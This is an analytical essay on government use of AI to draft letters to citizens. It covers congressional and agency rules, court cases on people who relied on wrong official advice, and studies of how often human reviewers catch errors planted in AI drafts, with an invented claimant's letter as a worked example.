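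The Senate has concentrated on which tools are secure enough. In 2023 it allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data. An October 2025 framework created a separate tier for official Senate data, and in March 2026 Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT became the first tools approved for it, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Every Senate employee can use Copilot and get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. POPVOX reports that Senate policy still advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information, so the approval evidently doesn't cover everything in a constituent's file.

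404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces in full the short approval memo sent to Senate staff. The memo recommends Copilot for drafting and editing documents, explains where the data stays, and refers staff to the Senate's AI policy and their own office's rules. It does not tell staff to check what the tool produces, though the unpublished AI policy may well do so.

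POPVOX also offers offices a template policy, the *Generative AI Use Policy*, which is stricter about output than the chambers' known rules. It requires staff to always fact-check what the tool produces, bars AI from making the final editorial decision on public-facing content, and holds individuals responsible for whatever they approve. An office can delete any of these requirements.

### What staff know about the rules

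The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published in August 2026, draws on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. The Post found the rules "poorly understood and seldom enforced". A former senior House staffer, whose office had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, called the arrangement "a free-for-all". Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules. One Republican aide knew that constituent data was off limits but admitted not knowing all the other rules.

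Possible penalties range from losing access to the tools to dismissal, fines and prison. Nobody the reporters asked could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Staff may be following the rules, but breaches may also go unreported, because the House relies largely on staff to report themselves or their colleagues, and they can't report a breach of a rule they don't know. The one widely noticed mistake, an amendment summary with a chatbot's text left in, broke no House rule.

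Two dozen interviews can't show what share of congressional staff know the rules, and people willing to talk to a reporter about AI may use it more freely than most. But Wilson, a director at POPVOX who trains congressional staff, gives a similar account in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). Wilson says staff at every training session on Capitol Hill report being unsure what is permitted. Wilson has a reason to stress the confusion, because the testimony is a request to Congress for $1 million for a new office to train staff, and people who attend training are presumably less sure of themselves than those who don't. Wilson also notes that the House's AI Center of Excellence has had no dedicated staff or funding.

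Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has gone further than either chamber. Her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches. They must take training and may not upload constituents' personal information, and the office does unannounced spot checks. The Washington Post does not report what the checks involve or what they have found. They could catch wrong answers if they compare finished letters with the incoming mail, but they would miss errors such as a false deadline if they only look for forbidden data in chat histories.

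Even a casual inspection makes some difference, though, because Slotkin's staff, unlike staff in most offices, can't reasonably assume that nobody will ever look at how they used the tool.

### National guidance for civil servants

Executive agencies publish more of their rules than Congress does, but the wording on review is loose.

In the United States, the main document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director to the heads of all departments. Its central oversight requirement, according to CDO Magazine's *5 Vital Takeaways from OMB’s AI Guidance for Federal Agencies*, is "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects.

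Most letters fall outside that definition. If an official decides Mr Hale's claim and a model drafts the letter telling him the outcome, the AI hasn't decided anything, even if the letter gives the wrong appeal date and he loses his payments as a result. Some letters could qualify, for instance if a model works out from the file whether someone is eligible and the official adopts its answer.

For everything else, Vought gave agencies 270 days, until the end of December 2025, to write their own policies on generative AI. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) followed in February. One of its goals is to "incorporate flexibility" for clarifications and unanticipated changes while ensuring responsible use. That is sensible because the tools change every few months, but it doesn't specify what a reviewer must do.

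American agencies may nevertheless end up with better evidence of review than European ones. The Federal Records Act requires them to determine which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are official records, and *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, by the National Archives' chief records officer (Fischer), explains how. Agencies can destroy these records only under a schedule that the Archives has approved. If an agency keeps both the AI draft and the letter it sent, an inspector can see what the reviewer changed. An unchanged draft would prove little about whether anyone had reviewed it, because it may have needed no corrections.

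The British equivalent is the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which in February 2025 replaced the framework that few officials had heard of. One of its ten principles is "You have meaningful human control at the right stages". For chatbots and similar tools, this principle calls for full testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. It is probably so general because it has to cover everything from fraud detection to letters. As a result, a manager who approves 200 letters a day without opening the case files could believe they are following it.

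Of the three, Canada's guidance comes closest to an instruction that a reviewer could follow. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, publishes a *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, under which institutions should "take responsibility for the content generated by these tools". Users should not treat the output as authoritative and should check it against trusted sources. Institutions should also identify content they produce with generative AI, which appears to include letters.

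An official who followed the Canadian advice would have caught most of the seven errors in the reply to Mr Hale, but probably not the missing paragraph about his daughter. To notice that omission, the official would have to reread the letter Mr Hale sent. Neither the EU's definition of review nor the central wording of these three documents specifically requires that.

### The citizen who relied on a wrong letter

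These rules concern what happens inside the office. Suppose they fail, and Mr Hale receives a letter, with an official's name at the bottom, telling him to report his earnings within 30 days. The real limit is 14 days. He reports them on day 25, and the office stops his payments for three months, even though he followed the letter and still has it.

In the United States he would probably lose. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. He wanted extra work as a school bus driver, so he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office gave him the old limit, both orally and on an out-of-date form, although Congress had changed the rule several years earlier. Richmond relied on the advice, earned more than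 the new limit, and lost six months of benefits worth $3,993.

A court might have applied estoppel if the dispute had been between private parties. This doctrine stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it. The Supreme Court refused to apply it here, by seven votes to two. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised the payment by law. Congress had not authorised a pension for people who earned as much as Richmond did, and a clerk's mistake could not authorise one. If it could, officials could in effect rewrite the statute by misreading it or by doing favours for friends.

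Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, also feared that liability would lead agencies to give less advice, and that people of limited means would suffer most. That concern applies to AI as well, since an agency that had to pay for every wrong answer would hesitate to launch a chatbot and might stop answering letters in any detail. But without any liability, agencies have little financial reason to fund reviewers.

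Richmond's form was out of date, like an old briefing note that a drafting tool might retrieve. The cause of the mistake did not affect the result, and it is hard to see why a court would treat a model's error more leniently than a clerk's.

The decision concerned money from the Treasury. The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other kinds of cases, but noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. Suing for damages is rarely an alternative, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many of its employees' wrongs, excludes claims based on misrepresentation.

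Congress has written a few exceptions. The tax authority must cancel a penalty that resulted from its own erroneous written advice if the taxpayer asked in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on the answer. The taxpayer still owes the tax itself. If misinformation from the Social Security Administration led someone not to apply for a benefit, the agency can treat them as having applied on the day they received the misinformation. Both statutes refer to information from an "officer or employee". A letter that an official approved and sent should qualify even if AI drafted it, but a chatbot's answer might not. If so, the official's signature has legal value even when the official didn't check the letter.

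Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions. This helps people whose claims a system wrongly rejected. Mr Hale's complaint is different because the letter was wrong, although the decision to stop his payments was correct under the rules.

He would have a better chance in England, though he might still lose. English courts recognise legitimate expectations, which can oblige a public body to honour what it told someone, or at least to take it into account. In the best-known case, *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority decided to close a home after promising Pamela Coughlan and other severely disabled patients that they could live there for as long as they chose. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the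 promise would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power.

The statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", in the words of an earlier tax case, and the citizen must have disclosed the relevant facts. An instruction such as "Please report your earnings within 30 days" is clear. But a footer warning that AI wrote the letter and that it may contain errors might count as a qualification. If it does, an office could weaken the citizen's claim by adding the footer, which would be perverse because such warnings are usually defended as transparency.

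A mistaken official statement is harder to enforce than a promise. *R v Secretary of State for Education, ex parte Begbie* (1999) arose when a new government abolished a scheme that paid for children to attend private schools. A pupil's family relied partly on a letter from the education secretary to another parent, which misstated how long children in the scheme would keep their places. The department corrected the error some weeks later. The Court of Appeal found for the government, holding that courts should be slow to bind a public authority permanently to a mistake and that the minister could not in any case act contrary to the statute.

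The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether the office had any discretion. If Parliament had fixed the limit at 14 days with no exceptions, Mr Hale's expectation would normally fail in England too, for much the same reason as Richmond's claim. If the rules let officials accept a late report for good cause, the letter would be a very strong reason to accept his. In *R (Bibi) v Newham London Borough Council* (2001), a council had promised homeless families secure housing within 18 months because it misunderstood its legal duties. The Court of Appeal required the council to take the families' expectation into account when it decided their cases, but did not order it to provide the homes.

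Few people with three months of missing payments can afford to go to court. A cheaper option in the UK is to complain to the department and then, through an MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation for bad advice, though ministers can refuse to pay it. Mr Hale needs the original letter for either route. If the office has kept its own copy, with a note of who approved it and what they checked, it will find it much harder to dispute what it told him.

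## Do human reviewers catch the errors in AI drafts?

A rule that relies on human review assumes that officials will notice the errors in a draft. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on doctors and occasionally on people who work with benefits. When they planted errors in the AI's text, reviewers usually left most of them in. How many the reviewers caught depended heavily on what they knew and what they could look up. Nobody seems to have tested this on real government letters.

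### Playing a legislator's aide

The early evidence on letters comes from *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023). Its 120 participants played staff in a US legislator's office, and each answered three letters on subjects such as health insurance and climate change, using Dispatch, a mock mail program built for the study. Forty wrote without help. Another forty could request single sentences from GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and the other forty could click a button for a complete draft.

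People with full drafts finished all three letters in 8.53 minutes on average, compared with 16.40 minutes for those who wrote alone. People with sentence suggestions took 15.77 minutes, probably because choosing between five options took as long as writing. In the full-draft group, 75.75% of the words in the final replies came from the model. Participants sent GPT-3's draft unchanged for 31 of their 120 replies (25.8%), and threw it away and started again for only two (1.67%). They also felt less like the authors of their letters than people with sentence suggestions did. Many said they would happily use the tool for their own email but were less comfortable with their legislator using it to answer them. A separate group of readers, however, rated the full-draft replies as more helpful than the unaided ones.

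Participants may have checked some of the 25.8% of letters they sent unchanged, since a reviewer can read a sound draft closely and find nothing to fix. They had nearly three minutes per letter, and the drafts averaged 74 words, which takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. An edit also doesn't show that someone reviewed the whole draft, because a person who adds a friendly opening line may not have read the rest.

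The study also cannot show how many errors people catch. Measuring that requires knowing how many errors the drafts contained and how many of them participants removed. Fu and colleagues had neither number, because they planted no errors and did not grade the drafts for accuracy. Participants discarded two of 120 drafts, which could mean that GPT-3 wrote well or that participants would accept anything. The participants were also members of the public who listed politics as a hobby and earned $5 for the session. They had no voting record or briefing pack to check a draft against, and no constituent would write back to complain.

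### Planted errors in messages to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had twenty practising primary care doctors answer patients' messages in a simulation, starting from AI drafts. The researchers planted errors in four of the drafts. Some were false statements and others were omissions that could harm the patient.

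In each faulty draft, 5 to 7 of the 20 doctors (25% to 35%) caught the error. Another 7 to 9 sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited it but left the error in. An office that judged its reviewers by how much they edit would have rated those doctors as careful.

Another medical simulation, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), had a similar result. Supervising doctors often edited the AI-written notes, mostly to make them shorter or tidier, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. Wordiness is easier to notice than a wrong dose, so reviewers are more likely to fix it.

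Benefits officials with the rules open would probably catch a higher share of wrong deadlines than the 25% to 35% of errors the doctors caught, and officials working from memory would probably catch a lower share. Doctors have years of training in the subject of the message and know that a mistake could kill someone, so in those respects they ought to outperform a junior caseworker. But many official errors are easier to settle. The rules give one answer to whether Mr Hale has 14 days or 30 to report his earnings, whereas two good doctors may disagree about how soon to see a patient with headaches.

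The simulation was also small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and people may take less care when the patient doesn't exist. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live hospital pilots used few of the drafts they were offered and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. This is more reassuring than the simulation, but it partly reflects clinicians' freedom to ignore a draft. The Department for Education expects its tool to handle 800 of every 1,000 queries, so it isn't planning for staff to ignore the tool.

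### Caseworkers and the food stamp rules

The planted-error study closest to Mr Hale's situation concerns SNAP, the US programme once known as food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about a client, such as whether a pensioner can deduct travel costs for a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers had set in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

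Thirty-five of the questions allowed a comparison between people who saw a wrong suggestion and people who saw a right one or none. The figures are the share of correct answers.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The row for easy questions matters most for oversight. Three quarters of caseworkers answered these questions correctly without a suggestion, but fewer than a third did when shown a wrong one. Lack of knowledge can't explain that drop, though the result rests on only four questions. Wrong suggestions did less damage on hard questions because most caseworkers would have gotten them wrong anyway.

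The caseworkers also turned down good advice, so excessive trust doesn't fully explain their errors. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored only 76%. The caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, as their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Telling them to be more sceptical would have prevented some errors and caused others.

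Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other outside tools, so the study measures how well people review from memory. Caseworkers with suggestions spent a median of 37 seconds on a question and those without spent 38, so the suggestions prompted no visible extra checking. Over a third of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers kept these participants in the main results, arguing that real caseworkers are distracted too, which seems right.

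Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

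### A trial where reviewers did well

The best counter-evidence comes from *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, in which Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on a tool for the adjudicators who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator writes to them with follow-up questions, which the tool drafted. Eight adjudicators worked on past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it.

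The trained adjudicators used the AI draft unchanged 22% of the time and abandoned it 1% of the time, much like the role-playing hobbyists in Dispatch. But the department's quality reviewers, who didn't know which version was which, strongly preferred the edited questionnaires to the model's raw drafts. Magesh and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it oneself would have shown it to be wrong. That hobbyists and trained adjudicators sent about the same share of drafts unedited is another reason not to read much into that number.

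The adjudicators had the claim on the screen beside the draft, and unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, they handled such claims for a living. They also did not rush. The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the full drafts in Dispatch had cut the work almost in half.

The trial shows that officials can improve AI drafts under very good conditions. The department chose the adjudicators, there was no backlog, and everyone knew that researchers were watching. Even without AI, the participants wrote better questionnaires than the department had originally sent in the same cases. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so we can't tell from the trial how many mistakes survived the editing. A clumsy follow-up question also wastes only some of a claimant's time, which is less serious than a wrong deadline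 that can lose them the whole payment.

### Why errors get past people who could have caught them

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before language models, first in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who argued that people with several things to do shift their attention away from the part a machine seems to be handling well. On this account, automation bias will be worst among the busiest staff, and laziness isn't the cause.

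It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to other people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark, which the researchers attributed either to a person or to AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the more than 1,300 teachers in the sample corrected an unfairly harsh mark less often when they thought AI had given it. But in the three Dutch experiments in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious.

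Either way, the Dutch result offers little reassurance to an office that sends letters. If officials trust a model's draft as much as a competent colleague's, they trust it too much, because a model can make up regulations, which a competent colleague wouldn't do.

Anchoring is a separate problem. People who start from a given number or text tend to stay close to it, even when they are trying to judge for themselves. In Dispatch, participants who wrote alone produced letters averaging 116 words, while those who started from a 74-word draft averaged 88, though they weren't told to be brief. In a simulation described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, doctors' edited replies likewise resembled the AI drafts in length and content more than they resembled what doctors wrote unaided. Anchoring makes omissions hard to catch because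 a reviewer who starts from the draft's two paragraphs is thinking about those two subjects, not the third one that Mr Hale raised.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's output seems to help reviewers catch its errors. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw the AI's figure, and they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in only about 7% of 560 assessments. This figure isn't comparable with the other rates, since the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. An official who opens an AI draft before reading the letter it answers hasn't formed a view first.

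### When errors are rare

Better models make errors rarer, which can make the remaining ones easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Errors are common in the experiments on AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Searching a picture isn't the same as reading a letter, but if an office's drafts are wrong one time in fifty, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than people do in those experiments.

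Some of this is boredom, but a perfectly alert reviewer would also cut back. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking is worth the time. Suppose a share *q* of drafts contains an error, finding an error that is there takes *κ* minutes on average, fixing it takes *R* minutes, and an error that escapes costs *c* minutes later on. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly *q*/*κ*, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while

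*q* > *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, and wastes ten hours if nobody catches it. A reviewer who wants to save time overall should then stop checking if fewer than one draft in 118 (5/590, or about 0.85%) contains an error.

The formula doesn't specify whose minutes *c* counts. Mr Hale loses three months of payments, but the office may lose only the half hour it takes to answer his complaint. Replacing 600 minutes with 30 raises the threshold to 5/20, or 25%, so a reviewer who counts only the office's time would pass drafts unchecked even if one in five were wrong. Reviewers don't do this calculation at their desks, and Lijo has no data on human reviewers, but a manager who sets targets for letters per hour has more or less decided for them that only the office's time counts.

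Careless review also looks like a success on a timesheet. Under the same assumptions, if more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes a draft. Most of that loss will be recorded in someone else's figures or not at all.

A reviewer who finds an error also has to fix it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did. Staff who volunteer to pilot a drafting tool are likely to be enthusiasts, so they may catch fewer errors.

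### Checking without the facts

Reviewers often can't find the error, although all of this assumes that they could. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal drafting, argues that finding a case the model omitted requires redoing the research. That is slightly too pessimistic for letters, since rereading Mr Hale's letter is enough to find the question that the reply ignored. But an approver who receives only the finished reply can check little beyond its tone.

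People miss many errors even when they have the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects catch rates from several medical studies. In one, clinicians who had the source beside the text found 50.4% of the omissions. That is well above the rate in the patient-message simulation, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to having the source.

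Citations can also make reviewers less likely to catch an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if no source seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time if one did. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been harder to spot regardless of the citations. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a tool that cites the department's briefing packs will solve the problem, because a leaflet on roughly the right subject can look like support.

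### When the draft changes the reviewer's mind

Some drafts contain no false statements but are still flawed, for example because they favour one side of a policy argument. Reviewers will find this slant hard to catch if the draft also shifts their own opinion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as might be expected when the assistant supplied some of the sentences, but so did their answers to an opinion survey afterwards.

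In two experiments with 2,582 people in all, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect on more political subjects (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither made a measurable difference. So an office can't rely on a brief warning in training to deal with slant.

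Both teams used deliberately biased models and measured opinions straight after the writing task. Commercial models may be less biased, or biased differently from one subject to the next. An official replying for a department also has an agreed position to follow, and can notice when a draft departs from it. The risk is greater in a legislator's office, where an aide writing about a new subject may have no agreed position yet. The first draft may well become that position, and the aide would then sincerely approve the letter.

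### Ben Green's argument, and a reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that the policies share a basic defect, because people can't reliably judge the quality of an algorithm's output or keep their overrides mostly to cases where it is wrong. In Green's view, training and explanations do little to change that.

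Green's second and more damaging point is that requiring human oversight that doesn't work does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the output is blamed instead of whoever bought the system. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly argues, drawing on work by Ruschemeier and Hondrich, that a person may be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine in practice. Green would have agencies first show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the tool goes into use.

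The strongest reply is that Green's evidence comes largely from a different task. Much of it concerns algorithms that predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't check a risk score against an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but a caseworker can check "Please report your earnings within 30 days" against the regulations. Colorado's adjudicators had the claim in front of them and improved the drafts, so it is too strong to say that people can't review drafts well.

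Defenders of AI drafting can also argue that an official who checks a good draft imperfectly may do better than one working without AI. The Los Angeles caseworkers scored 49% on their own and 73% with a chatbot that was right 80% to 93% of the time. A citizen who wants a correct answer should prefer the caseworkers with the chatbot, even though they are bad at spotting its mistakes.

The gain in accuracy is a good argument for using the chatbot, but it is weak evidence that reviewers catch the chatbot's errors. If most of the gain comes from the chatbot being right, an office is mistaken to rely on its reviewers to make a mediocre chatbot safe. The averages also hide the fact that some clients with easy questions get wrong answers when a caseworker working alone would have given them the right ones.

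Green's claim about human ability is therefore too broad for letters, but the demand for evidence is still justified. The ability to check a deadline against the regulations helps Mr Hale only if somebody uses it, and the doctors who missed two thirds of the errors were presumably able to find them. The Crown Prosecution Service relies mostly on an author, a reviewer and an approver to catch fabrications in its letters. To meet Green's standard, it would have to plant some fabrications and count how many they find.

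## What does a review that can catch errors involve, and what does it cost?

If an office plants errors in its letters and reviewers miss most of them, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is a good place to start looking for what to fix. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold.

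| Condition | What it means | How an office can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change what happens | Count the drafts that reviewers rejected last month, and see whether any went out anyway |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the situation to see a risk and what to do about it | Pick a sentence in a draft and ask the reviewer to open its source |
| Self-control | The reviewer can choose a course of action and stay attentive enough to follow it through | Compare the number of letters per shift with the time a full check takes |
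| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to prevent harm | Look at what the reviewer's targets reward |

The last column adapts the conditions to letters. Sterz and colleagues had riskier systems in mind, such as factory robots and software that ranks university applicants.

A "pseudo-option" is a choice that overseers have in name only, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A correspondence team has one if its reviewers can reject a draft but must still clear 60 letters by five o'clock. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one.

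Holding reviewers to account can also backfire, because people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. An office that requires a written reason for every rejection should therefore require one for every approval. Reviewers' intentions are the hardest condition to check, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. This is a reason not to assign anyone eight hours of only approvals.

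These conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough. A reviewer could meet all four and still miss errors. The clinicians who had the source beside the text found only half of the omissions. An office can use the conditions to decide what to arrange, but it still has to count the errors.

### One letter, step by step

Ms Doyle, an invented claimant, applied under an invented scheme for help with her rent. On 3 March the office refused, because she had £8,400 in savings and the limit is £6,000. She writes back that £4,000 of the money belongs to her mother, whose bills she pays. She asks whether it counts, by what date she can appeal, and whether she can get any help in the meantime, because her landlord is losing patience. On 21 March the office's model produces this AI draft:

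> Dear Ms Doyle, Thank you for your letter. I am so sorry to hear what a worrying time this has been for you and your mother. We cannot take your application forward at this stage, because your savings of £10,400 are above our limit of £6,000. Under rule 12, money that you look after for a relative counts as your own. If you disagree, you can appeal within 30 days of the date of this letter. In the meantime, we will ask your landlord to hold off on any action.

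It reads well, and six things are wrong with it.

The reviewer reads Ms Doyle's letter before opening the draft, to avoid anchoring on it. A drawback, according to Sterz and colleagues, is that people like a system less when it forces them to think first.

Next the reviewer lists Ms Doyle's questions. She asked three, and the draft doesn't answer the third. It has a sentence about the landlord where that answer should be, and a reviewer without a list could easily mistake that sentence for an answer. The draft should have said that the local council runs a hardship fund with its own form.

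The longest step is checking every claim of fact or law against its source. The case file gives the claimant's savings as £8,400 and the draft gives £10,400, both over the limit. However, the real rule 12 excludes money held for someone else if the claimant can prove whose it is, and £4,000 of the savings is her mother's. Without that money, the case file's figure falls to £4,400, which is under the limit, while the draft's falls to £6,400, which is still over it. A reviewer who corrected the rule but not the figure would still think the refusal was right.

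The deadline is the easiest error to miss. The rule allows 30 days, so a reviewer who looks for "30 days" in the rules will find it and move on. But the period runs from the decision of 3 March, so Ms Doyle's last day is 2 April, while under the draft she could wait until 20 April.

The reviewer then underlines each sentence about what the office will do and asks who will do it. Nobody in this office contacts landlords, so the reviewer has to delete the sentence saying the office will.

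The reviewer checks tone late because reviewers left to themselves tend to start with it. The draft is kind enough, but "not in a position to take your application forward at this stage" could leave Ms Doyle thinking that her claim is still open, so the reviewer writes "We have refused your application" instead. Unclear refusals seem to be a typical weakness of AI drafts. In a trial at MBIE, New Zealand's business ministry, Templer and Jackson, in *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, found that Microsoft's Copilot helped with a sympathetic tone but was "less good at saying 'no'".

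Finally, the reviewer decides what to do and records it. The check has shown that the refusal itself may be wrong, so correcting the letter isn't enough. The reviewer sends the case to someone who can reconsider it, and tells Ms Doyle to appeal by 2 April in any event. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* recommends keeping the source and the AI draft and making the corrections visible, since a note that someone used AI is little help if nobody can tell which words the AI wrote. Listing the documents the reviewer opened in the record would also show that the review was substantive.

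| Step | What it finds in the draft | Minutes (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the citizen's letter | Nothing yet, but the next step depends on it | 1 |
| List the questions | No answer about help with the rent | 1 |
| Check claims against the file and rules | Wrong savings, wrong rule 12, wrong start to the appeal period | 5 |
| Check promises | An approach to the landlord that nobody will make | 1 |
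| Judge tone | A refusal that doesn't sound like one | 1 |
| Decide and record | A decision that someone should look at again | 1 |

Checklists in use tend to be shorter. Templer and Jackson recommend a mandatory one that covers factual accuracy, policy alignment, tone and the limits of the minister's portfolio. It omits completeness, which they did assess when marking the letters in their own trial, so a reviewer who followed the checklist exactly could leave Ms Doyle's third question unanswered.

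### How many errors get through

Suppose an office produces 10,000 AI drafts a month, 5% of them contain a consequential error, and each review takes the ten minutes above. These are all assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A 30% catch rate is about what the doctors achieved in the patient-message simulation, and 60% is optimistic compared with most experiments.

| Review | Errors caught | Errors sent | Hours of review |
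|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 150 | 350 | 1,667 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 300 | 200 | 1,667 |
| Two reviewers, 60% each, independent | 420 | 80 | 3,333 |
| Two reviewers, 60% each, with shared blind spots | 343 | 157 | 3,333 |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that the second reviewer catches 60% of the 200 errors the first one missed, leaving 80. That would be true only if both reviewers missed errors at random. In practice, the first reviewer mostly misses errors that are hard to spot, and those are hard for the second reviewer to spot too.

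In the last row, neither reviewer can find 150 of the 500 errors, perhaps because the office's copy of the rules is out of date. A reviewer who catches 300 errors is therefore catching six in seven of the other 350. At the same rate, the second reviewer catches about 43 of the 50 findable errors that the first missed, and 157 errors still go out. Real results could be worse, because each reviewer may relax knowing that the other also checks the letter.

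The first reviewer spends 5.6 hours for each error caught. The second spends 13.9 hours if the two are independent, and nearly 39 if they share blind spots. An office that can afford a second reviewer would do better to divide the work, so that one could compare the citizen's letter with the reply and the other could check the reply against the rules, ideally with a fresh copy.

### What is left of the time saved

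The Department for Education expects its drafting tool to save 29 minutes a letter, so 10,000 drafts a month would save 4,833 hours. Fully reviewing each draft once would take about a third of the time saved, and reviewing it twice would take more than two thirds, leaving 1,500 hours. Some of that review time isn't additional, since offices normally checked letters before they had AI. On these figures, an office can review letters properly and still save time.

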